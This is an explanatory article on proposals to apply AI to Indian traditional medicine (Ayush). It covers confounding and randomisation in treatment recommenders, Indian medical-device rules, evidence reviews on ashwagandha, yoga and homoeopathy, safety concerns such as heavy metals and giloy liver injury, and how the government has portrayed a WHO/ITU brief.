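The reasons doctors choose a treatment often affect recovery too. Suppose they give treatment A, a gentle diet, mostly to mild cases and treatment B, a demanding course of purges, mostly to severe ones. With either treatment, 80% of mild cases and 30% of severe cases recover.

| | Treatment A | Treatment B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild cases | 640 of 800 recover (80%) | 160 of 200 recover (80%) |
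| Severe cases | 60 of 200 recover (30%) | 240 of 800 recover (30%) |
| All cases | 700 of 1,000 recover (70%) | 400 of 1,000 recover (40%) |

The treatments are equally effective, and possibly neither works, but software that uses only the bottom row will recommend A because it seems better by 30 percentage points. This difference is due to confounding, because severity influences both the choice of treatment and the outcome. A hundred times as many records would only give more precise estimates of the same 70% and 40%.

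The standard remedy is to adjust for severity, either by comparing mild cases with mild and severe with severe, or by calculating what each treatment would achieve in the same mix of patients. If half the cases are mild and half severe, both treatments come to 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 30% = 55%, and the false difference disappears.

This works only if the records contain the severity, and contain it accurately. Suppose staff record the wrong severity for one patient in five:

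| Recorded severity | Recovery with A | Recovery with B |
|---|---|---|
| Mild | 524 of 680 (77%) | 176 of 320 (55%) |
| Severe | 176 of 320 (55%) | 224 of 680 (33%) |

A now looks 22 points better in both mild and severe cases. Adjusting for severity with records that are 80% correct has removed only about a quarter of the false difference. A careful reader would find the remaining advantage more convincing because it appears in both groups. Adjusting for prakriti would be even less reliable, because practitioners often disagree about it.

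Some influences won't be in the records. Richer patients may be able to afford both the more expensive herb and better food. Many patients in India take conventional medicines alongside Ayurvedic ones, and a clinic may not ask about them.

Randomisation evens out these unrecorded differences. If a coin toss decides who gets A and who gets B, each group will have roughly the same mix of mild and severe cases, and of rich and poor patients. With 1,000 patients in each group, both treatments in the example would show about 55% recovery, and any difference due to chance would usually be within four or five points.

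Assigning treatments by coin toss can't recover the results of patients who don't return. If 40 of 100 patients get better, and 30 of them come back for a check-up along with only 20 of the other 60, the clinic's records will show 30 recoveries among 50 patients, or 60% instead of 40%. Comparing A with B also can't show whether either is better than no treatment, because that requires a suitable control group.

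### What clinicians' feedback can add

A practitioner reviewing a recommendation can catch problems the software missed. For example, liquorice is common in Ayurvedic medicines but can raise blood pressure, so a good physician would remove it from a plan for someone with hypertension. Feedback like this makes the system safer. Developers could also collect a few hundred such cases in advance and count how many the software gets wrong, which is one useful way to test a treatment recommender without waiting for patients to recover.

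Approval is much weaker evidence that a treatment works. If the reward is a clinician's rating, the software will learn to suggest what clinicians already like. PIB reports that AI-recommended diagnoses helped in 12 million consultations on the government's telemedicine service between April 2023 and November 2025, but this figure doesn't measure how often the suggestions were right.

Using patients' outcomes as the reward is better in principle, but the confounding can remain. In the example above, the software would start by recommending A to everyone. Doctors would still use A for mild cases and override the recommendation for severe ones. A would keep its 70% recovery rate, so each new month of data would reinforce the software's recommendation.

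Reinforcement learning can escape this loop if the program sometimes chooses between reasonable treatments at random and doctors follow its choice. That would be an experiment on patients, who should know about it and be able to refuse. IndiaAI asks for "real-world validation" in the challenge document but does not mention randomisation or a comparison group.

The treatment recommender is the hardest part to validate and the most likely to harm a patient directly. The ministry could reasonably deploy the dictation tool long before the recommender. It could also start with a narrower recommender that only warns about dangerous combinations, since pharmacologists can check those warnings one by one.

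### What Indian rules require

Under India's Medical Devices Rules of 2017, software has counted as a medical device since April 2020 if its maker intends it to diagnose, prevent, monitor or treat any disease. The national regulator, the Central Drugs Standard Control Organisation, sorts devices into four classes by risk, and makers need a licence for all but the simplest devices. A new kind of device may also need a clinical investigation, which requires the regulator's permission and an ethics committee's approval.

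A program that recommends treatment for high blood pressure seems to fit this definition, which has no exception for traditional medicine. Dictation software and outbreak alerts probably fall outside it, because they don't diagnose or treat an individual. An app that identifies healthy users' prakriti probably falls outside it too, unless its maker says it can predict or prevent disease.

The challenge's application form asks for ethical or regulatory clearance only "if secured". This is odd for the Ayush task, because IndiaAI asked for products already in use, and a treatment recommender already in use should probably have had a licence. The wording may simply reflect that one form covers all three tasks, including a tool for settling payment disputes, which needs no medical licence.

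The newer policies on health AI are less strict. In February 2026 the health ministry released the Strategy for AI in Healthcare for India (SAHI), which PIB describes as "recommendatory", so developers have no legal duty to follow it. Alongside it, the government launched BODH, a platform where developers can test health AI before large-scale use. The Indian Institute of Technology in Kanpur developed BODH with the National Health Authority. PIB does not describe the test as compulsory. BODH would suit the dictation tool well, but testing a treatment recommender there against old prescriptions would again reward it for matching doctors' habits.

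India's 2020 telemedicine guidelines allow AI to assist a doctor during a remote consultation but forbid it to advise patients or prescribe medicines itself. IndiaAI's design is compatible with this rule as long as a practitioner makes the final decision. But a practitioner in a crowded clinic may have only a minute or two to read the AI's plan, so the ministry would need to measure how often doctors change bad plans.

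## Whether AI can supply evidence for traditional medicine

Kavita Jain, who signed the memorandum for the Ayush ministry, expects AI to open new avenues for "evidence-based research", according to IANS. The coverage contains no argument for this prediction, but it seems to need three premises:

1. Ayush practice includes treatments that work, or that are promising enough to test.
2. The evidence for them is thin partly because the data are scattered and hard to analyse.
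3. AI can organise and analyse those data.

Each claim is partly true. The one about scattered data is the weakest, because most Ayush treatments lack controlled trials, and AI cannot analyse trials that have not been run.

### Ashwagandha, yoga and homoeopathy

At least one Ayurvedic plant has already produced a modern medicine. Indian physicians had long used the root of *Rauvolfia serpentina*, and in 1949 the Bombay cardiologist Rustom Jal Vakil reported that it lowered blood pressure. Chemists isolated its main active compound, reserpine, in 1952, and doctors prescribed it widely until better drugs replaced it.

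Ashwagandha, the plant *Withania somnifera*, is a current candidate. Marchi, Grenzi and colleagues (2025), in *The effect of Withania somnifera (Ashwagandha) on mental health symptoms*, pooled 14 randomised trials with 713 people who had conditions such as anxiety, insomnia or depression. Most trials compared the herb with a placebo, typically for eight weeks. Ten measured anxiety, and the team put their different questionnaires on one scale:

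standardised difference = (average score with ashwagandha − average score without) / standard deviation.

The standardized mean difference was −1.62, with a 95% confidence interval from −2.66 to −0.57. If the scores follow a bell curve, the average patient on ashwagandha ended up less anxious than about 95% of the comparison group. In depression trials, antidepressants differ from placebo by only about 0.3, so readers should be suspicious of a herb that appears five times as strong.

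One trial used 12,000 mg a day, when the median dose was 600 mg, and leaving it out reduces the effect to −1.13. Marchi and colleagues also found signs of publication bias, meaning that unfavourable trials may have stayed unpublished. A standard correction barely changed the estimate, but such corrections work poorly when results vary as much as these did. In a second analysis the average effect was −1.23, and the true effects in different trials had a standard deviation of 1.71. The effect in a new trial could therefore lie anywhere in the range

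−1.23 ± 1.96 × 1.71, or from about −4.6 to +2.1,

which runs from an implausibly large benefit to serious harm. Marchi and colleagues rate the certainty of the evidence as low for anxiety and very low for depression, partly because of weak blinding. Ashwagandha may well reduce anxiety somewhat, and it deserves a large trial with a standardised extract. Six of the 14 trials did not even report the concentration of withanolides, the plant's main active compounds.

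The evidence on yoga is better, but the effects are smaller. A 2022 Cochrane review by Susan Wieland and colleagues covered 21 trials of yoga for chronic low back pain, with 2,223 participants. After three months, people who did yoga rated their pain about 4.5 points lower on a 100-point scale than people who did no exercise, which is less than the 15 points or so that usually matter to patients. Yoga improved movement about as much as other back exercises did, so it seems a reasonable exercise for people who enjoy it.

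Homoeopaths can cite a favourable review, *Efficacy of homoeopathic treatment* (Hamre, Glockmann and colleagues, 2023). It compared six meta-analyses, each of which pooled placebo-controlled trials for many illnesses. Homoeopathy beat placebo in all five that reported a combined result for all their trials, and in three of the four that also reported one for high-quality trials alone. The review rated the evidence for individually chosen remedies as high quality. The paper lists an affiliation with the body that sets standards for homoeopathic medicines in the United States.

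The underlying meta-analyses are much less encouraging. *Randomised placebo-controlled trials of individualised homeopathic treatment* (Mathie and colleagues, 2014) found that 29 of 32 trials had an unclear or high risk of bias, and concluded that the other three were too few for a decisive answer. *Randomised, double-blind, placebo-controlled trials of non-individualised homeopathic treatment* (Mathie and colleagues, 2017), which covered standard remedies, found a small effect across all trials but no significant effect in the three reliable ones. In 2005, Aijing Shang and colleagues had found an effect across 110 trials, but it disappeared when they kept only the eight that were large and well conducted.

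Inert pills and biased small trials would produce this pattern, and they are the most likely explanation because a 30C remedy almost certainly contains none of its starting substance. *Clinical research on homeopathic preparations* (2026), a plan by homoeopathy researchers for a new series of reviews, describes a lack of reliable evidence that meets current standards.

A verdict on "Ayush" as a whole would be meaningless. Some reviewers already separate the evidence for each system. *Ayurveda in Contemporary Clinical Practice* (2026) cites a 12-week yoga programme for people at risk of heart disease and diabetes, and warns readers not to treat it as direct evidence for Ayurveda.

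### Heavy metals and liver injury

Nobody in the 14 ashwagandha trials died or dropped out because of a severe side effect. This is reassuring about common harms but not rare ones. If no case occurs among *n* patients, the true rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*. The trials gave ashwagandha to 360 people, so a severe reaction in one user in 120 could have escaped notice. Doctors in several countries have reported liver injuries in people taking it.

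Some Ayurvedic products also contain toxic metals. In 2008 Robert Saper and colleagues tested 193 products bought online from American and Indian manufacturers, and found lead, mercury or arsenic in about 21%. The share was 41% for rasa shastra medicines, which contain metals or minerals by design, and 17% for the rest.

Makers of rasa shastra medicines reply that the metals are intended ingredients, and that repeated heating and treatment with plant juices make them safe. The chemical form matters, since the gut absorbs mercury sulphide much less readily than many other mercury compounds. But doctors have treated people for lead poisoning caused by Ayurvedic medicines, and intentional use also doesn't account for the metals in products that should contain none. The Indian government has required heavy-metal tests on exports of purely herbal medicines since 2006.

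The ministry's sharpest dispute with doctors has been over giloy (*Tinospora cordifolia*), a climbing plant that many Indians took during the Covid-19 pandemic to strengthen their immunity. In 2021 liver specialists in Mumbai described six patients with liver injury after taking it. The ministry called the link misleading, saying that the doctors had not analysed what the patients took and that it might have been a related plant, *Tinospora crispa*.

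That was a fair scientific objection, but it weakened in 2022, when doctors at 13 Indian centres reported 43 such patients. Many had a form of hepatitis in which the immune system attacks the liver, a plausible effect of a herb meant to stimulate immunity. The ministry repeated that giloy was safe. The injury may be very rare, but case reports cannot establish how common it is because nobody counted the people who took giloy without trouble.

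In *Ayurveda in Preventive and Supportive Healthcare*, Rahiman, Prakash and colleagues (2026) are more open about these problems. Their review lists contamination, adulteration, interactions with other drugs and poor reporting of side effects among the obstacles to wider use. The first author works at the All India Institute of Ayurveda, one of the ministry's institutes.

Rahiman and colleagues propose using AI to find patterns in reports of side effects. Large, connected datasets would help with this. By the same rule of three, investigators would need records of about 30,000 users, more than any ordinary trial includes, to be reasonably sure of seeing even one case of a reaction that affects one in 10,000. The software would still depend on doctors asking patients which herbs they take and recording the answers.

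### Are the data scattered, or are the trials missing?

For benefits, the ashwagandha review is a useful test of the claim about scattered data. Marchi and colleagues searched six databases, screened 387 records, read 20 papers in full and used 14. Two people could do the first screening in a few days, so a faster search would have saved little time. The team lacked large trials with proper blinding.

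Marchi and colleagues acknowledge that the search may have missed trials because it covered biomedical databases and not specialist collections on traditional medicine. Indian journals and the theses of Ayurveda graduates could contain more trials, and AI could help find and translate them. But trials that appear only in a thesis are unlikely to be larger or better blinded than the published ones.

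Researchers in the field have complained about the shortage of evidence for years. *Bridging Ayurveda with evidence-based scientific approaches in medicine* (2014) counted one review on Ayurveda among the 7,864 in the Cochrane Library, compared with five on homoeopathy and 14 on traditional Chinese medicine.

Sometimes researchers have enough patients but no comparison group. The ministry's Ayurveda research council, CCRAS, enrolled 240 people with rheumatoid arthritis between December 2023 and March 2024. *Effectiveness of Composite Ayurveda Regimen in a Black Box Design* (Makhija, Mata and colleagues, 2025) describes the plan to give everyone the same combination of Ayurvedic treatments and compare each patient's condition before and after. "Black box" means the researchers test the whole combination without trying to separate its parts.

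The symptoms of rheumatoid arthritis come and go, and people are more likely to join a study when their symptoms are bad. Many would improve over the following weeks with any treatment or none, and this study cannot separate that improvement from the effect of the medicines. The researchers could have kept the black box and given half the patients a placebo or standard care. If about half of each group had improved, a trial with 120 patients per group would have measured the difference in improvement rates to within about 13 percentage points.

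Where Indian researchers have run controlled trials, the results have often been modest. In *Ayurveda–modern medicine interface*, Chopra, Saluja and Tillu (2010) summarise their trials of standardised Ayurvedic drugs for arthritis. The drugs were consistently safe but often not clearly better than the comparison treatment. AI could not have learned this from clinic records, because the reasons for choosing a treatment also affect recovery.

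### Individualised treatment and randomised trials

Many Ayurveda researchers think standard trials test the wrong thing. *Ayurveda for all*, a set of proposals for 2011, calls methods developed for biomedicine inappropriate for Ayush and prefers trials of whole systems of treatment. The argument is strongest when it concerns what physicians do in practice. An Ayurvedic physician may give two people with the same arthritis different herbs, diets and massages, then change them a month later. A trial that gives everyone one herb in a fixed dose does not test this kind of treatment.

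Such a trial could also miss a real effect. Suppose a herb raises the recovery rate from 30% to 60% in vata patients, who are a third of all patients, and does nothing for the others. In a trial of all patients, recovery would be 40% with the herb and 30% without. With 100 people in each group, the margin of error on that difference would be about 13 points, so the researchers would probably conclude that the herb had no clear effect.

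Homoeopaths make the same complaint. *Dissemination of evidence-based homeopathy before Brazilian medical institutions* (2026) dismisses trials that gave everyone the same remedy, such as arnica for inflammation, because homoeopathic remedies are supposed to be chosen for each patient.

Researchers can test individualised treatment in randomised trials. The physician examines each patient and prescribes whatever seems best. A pharmacist then follows a random list and supplies either the prescribed medicine or a matching placebo, without telling the physician or the patient which it is. The prescription can change at every visit. Mathie and colleagues found 32 trials of individualised homoeopathy, which shows that this is practical.

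Ayurveda researchers have also tested individualised treatment in a placebo-controlled trial. In *Double-blind, randomized, controlled, pilot study comparing classic ayurvedic medicine, methotrexate*, Furst, Manorama and colleagues (2011) used a "double dummy" design to compare Ayurveda with methotrexate, the standard drug for rheumatoid arthritis. One group received Ayurvedic medicines and placebo methotrexate, another received methotrexate and placebo Ayurvedic medicines, and a third received both real treatments. Ram Manohar, one of the researchers, presented the trial at a congress. According to a report on the congress, *Advent of a Link between Ayurveda and Modern Health Science*, the physicians individualised the treatment and changed medicines during it. Manohar also argued there that research must preserve Ayurveda's holism, which he evidently thought was compatible with using a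 placebo.

All three groups did about equally well over 36 weeks, and the Ayurveda group had the fewest side effects. This is weak evidence that the treatments are equally good, because only 12 patients took Ayurveda alone and 14 took methotrexate alone. If half of each group improved, the 95% margin of error on the difference would be

1.96 × √(0.25/12 + 0.25/14) ≈ 0.39,

or 39 percentage points either way. A German committee's *Recommendations of the committee on complementary medicine and nutrition* notes that the analysis also left out 18 randomised patients, and that on the strictest measure of improvement methotrexate did significantly better at 24 weeks.

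Furst and colleagues called for larger studies, and the ministry has since begun one. Udayavani's *Ayush Ministry initiates clinical trial on Ayurveda's efficacy in rheumatoid arthritis treatment* describes AMRA, a double-dummy trial at several centres, with CCRAS as a partner and Furst as monitor. The trial's results do not seem to have been published. If well run, AMRA would add more to the evidence than any analysis of existing arthritis records.

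Massage and diet are harder to disguise. *Comparative effectiveness of a complex Ayurvedic treatment and conventional standard care* (Witt, Michalsen and colleagues, 2013) describes the plan for a trial that would randomly assign patients with knee osteoarthritis to a tailored Ayurvedic programme or conventional care. The results, published in 2018, covered 151 patients. The Ayurveda group improved by 61 points on a standard arthritis questionnaire, and the conventional care group by 32. That is a large difference, but everyone knew which treatment they were getting, and people who volunteer for a study of Ayurveda may be hoping to receive it.

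Researchers can even run a trial on one person, called an N-of-1 trial, in which the patient alternates between a medicine and a placebo in random order without knowing which is which. *The N-of-1 Trials and where to use them in Rheumatology* (2025) describes the design as the closest to individualised medicine. If the medicine has no effect, the probability that the patient does better on it than on the placebo in all five pairs of periods is (1/2)⁵, or about 3%. The method suits a daily herb for stable, chronic pain, but it would not work for a course of purges whose effects are supposed to last for months.

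### Searching texts and identifying plants

AI is more promising at the start of research, when scientists are deciding what to test. The best precedent, which did not involve AI, is the Chinese chemist Tu Youyou's search for a malaria drug in sweet wormwood in 1971. Extracts made with heat gave inconsistent results, but a fourth-century text recommended soaking the plant in cold water and wringing out the juice. Tu switched to a low-temperature method, and the extract cured infected mice. It led to artemisinin, now the basis of standard malaria treatment.

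A language model could search thousands of digitised manuscripts for such details of preparation. It could also go through the more than 43,000 studies on the Ayush Research Portal and record which had a control group, how many patients took part and what each medicine contained. This work is feasible now, though researchers would need to check a sample by hand, and it would give them a list of the treatments that most need a proper trial.

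Plant recognition also works reasonably well. *Mapping the application of artificial intelligence in traditional medicine* (2025), a technical brief from the World Health Organization and the International Telecommunication Union, describes an Indian system that separates a leaf from its background and identifies the species from its colour and texture. It was right 93.3% of the time, which is good enough to help a student in a botanical garden. Factories often receive dried roots or powder instead, and identifying those would take chemical or genetic tests, which AI can also help interpret.

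### Screening plant compounds

To screen compounds by computer, researchers first choose a protein involved in a disease. A docking program then tries each compound in many positions against the protein's surface and estimates how tightly it would bind. Researchers then test the best candidates in a laboratory.

Suppose a library has 10,000 plant compounds, of which 20 block the protein. If the program selects 15 of these and wrongly selects 2% of the rest, the laboratory has about 215 compounds to test instead of 10,000, although about 93% of those selected do not block the protein.

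The WHO and ITU brief describes a study from the Democratic Republic of the Congo. Researchers asked villagers which plants they used for influenza, recorded 40, and simulated how compounds from the plants would bind to their targets. They concluded that lemongrass and a relative of basil could be effective. The brief presents this as "validating" the plants' potential, but the simulation did not test whether either plant stops the virus in a dish of cells or in a patient.

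A compound from ashwagandha has got further. A team at Boston Children's Hospital wanted a drug that would make the body respond better to leptin, a hormone that reduces appetite. They knew that celastrol, a compound from a Chinese medicinal plant, did this in mice, so they used a computer to search a library for compounds that change gene activity in cells in a similar pattern. One match was withaferin A, the compound from ashwagandha.

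The team reported in 2016 that withaferin A reduced the weight of obese mice by 20–25%. Mice that could not make or respond to leptin lost very little weight, which supports the predicted mechanism. The compound also improved the animals' blood sugar control. The search did not need newer machine learning methods, but AI projects would need to follow the same sequence, from a prediction to an experiment that could refute it.

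However, this finding does not support the traditional use of ashwagandha, which Ayurvedic texts recommend to help thin people gain weight. The mice received injections of one purified compound, and there do not appear to have been human trials of it for obesity. Computational screening uses traditional medicine as a source of interesting chemicals, and it can succeed even when the traditional explanation is wrong.

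### Designing better trials

WHO and ITU also expect AI to help choose patients, doses and outcomes for trials. A program could find out which patients responded in earlier studies, or estimate how many people a clinic could recruit. It needs to begin from sound results, though. A common rule for a trial with an 80% chance of detecting a real effect is

patients per group ≈ 16 / (standardised difference)².

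A planning tool that uses the ashwagandha estimate of 1.62 will recommend about 6 patients per group, but if the true effect is 0.3, the trial needs about 178 per group. By relying on the existing literature, the tool would recommend another small trial of the kind that made that literature unreliable. A statistician could easily correct this by assuming a smaller effect.

### Ayurgenomics

Ayurgenomics is the search for genes and other biological features that are associated with prakriti. Researchers led by India's Institute of Genomics and Integrative Biology published the first large result in 2008. They found differences in blood tests and gene activity between healthy people of extreme vata, pitta and kapha types. In 2010 they reported that pitta and kapha people tended to have different variants of EGLN1, a gene involved in the body's response to low oxygen.

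Some of these differences would appear even if prakriti were an arbitrary category. Physicians judge kapha partly from a heavy build, and heavier people on average have different levels of blood fats. A useful study would test whether prakriti predicts an illness or a drug's effect after accounting for weight, age and sex, which are much easier to measure.

Genetic studies also produce false leads by chance. If a study tests a million variants at the usual 5% threshold, about 50,000 would seem to be associated with prakriti even if none were. Geneticists therefore use a threshold of about 0.05/1,000,000, or 5 × 10⁻⁸, and then check the finding in other people. AI can also search for combinations of variants, but this gives it more chances to find a meaningless pattern.

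Some of the field's basic tests are still only proposals. *Predicting susceptibility to inflammaging using a genetic inflammatory index* (2026) suggests comparing inflammation-related genes across prakriti types in three age groups. Each participant would need to get the same type from a physician and the AyuSoft questionnaire program, with one dosha making up perhaps 60% or more. These criteria should give more reliable labels than one doctor's opinion, but they would exclude many people with mixed types, so a positive result might not apply to most patients.

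### The World Health Organization's brief

Indian officials often cite the WHO and ITU brief, released in July 2025, as international recognition of their work. It surveys how people use, or might use, AI in traditional medicine, a subject WHO and ITU call "mostly unexplored". It does not assess whether any Ayush treatment works. Its Indian examples are mainly Ayurgenomics, the leaf-identification system and the Traditional Knowledge Digital Library.

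The government's descriptions go further. News On AIR's *WHO recognises India's pioneering efforts in integrating AI with traditional medicine* (2025) is the state broadcaster's account, and PIB summarised the brief in a table in February 2026:

| Subject | Indian government account | WHO and ITU's brief |
|---|---|---|
| AI for pulse and prakriti diagnosis | Is "improving accuracy" (News On AIR) | Traditional diagnosis "can also benefit" from AI |
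| How drugs act in the body | WHO recognises India's use of AI (News On AIR) | A possible use, in a list of areas with limited or no evidence; no Indian project named |
| Sensors for the taste of medicines | WHO recognises India's work (News On AIR) | In the same list; no Indian project named |
| Ayurgenomics | Part of "a global model" (PIB) | A project that "seeks to identify" markers of disease |
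| Ayush Grid | Part of "a global model" (PIB) | Not named in the main text |

Some of the praise is accurate. WHO and ITU do credit India with launching the first digital library of traditional knowledge, and they commend it, along with Brazil, China, Japan and South Korea, for efforts to use digital technology in health care. But they also found no public evidence that national digital-health plans had fully integrated traditional medicine.

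The Ministry of Ayush told parliament in December 2025 that the WHO brief recognised India's "innovation and implementation" of AI. The answer did not mention the ministry's part in the brief. According to The Week's *India's Ayush 'innovations' featured in WHO's brief on AI in traditional medicine* (2025), the ministry said the brief had followed a proposal from India. WHO thanks the ministry for financial support and lists Rajesh Kotecha, the ministry's top civil servant, among the contributors. Of the 36 outside experts named in the acknowledgements, 21 work in India, including 16 at the All India Institute of Ayurveda.

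India proposed the brief, helped pay for it and supplied most of its outside experts, so it is poor evidence of independent recognition. However, WHO reviewed the experts' declarations of interest and found no conflicts, and governments normally fund work on subjects they care about. The brief is also more cautious than the ministry's publicity, so the funding does not seem to have led to a flattering conclusion.
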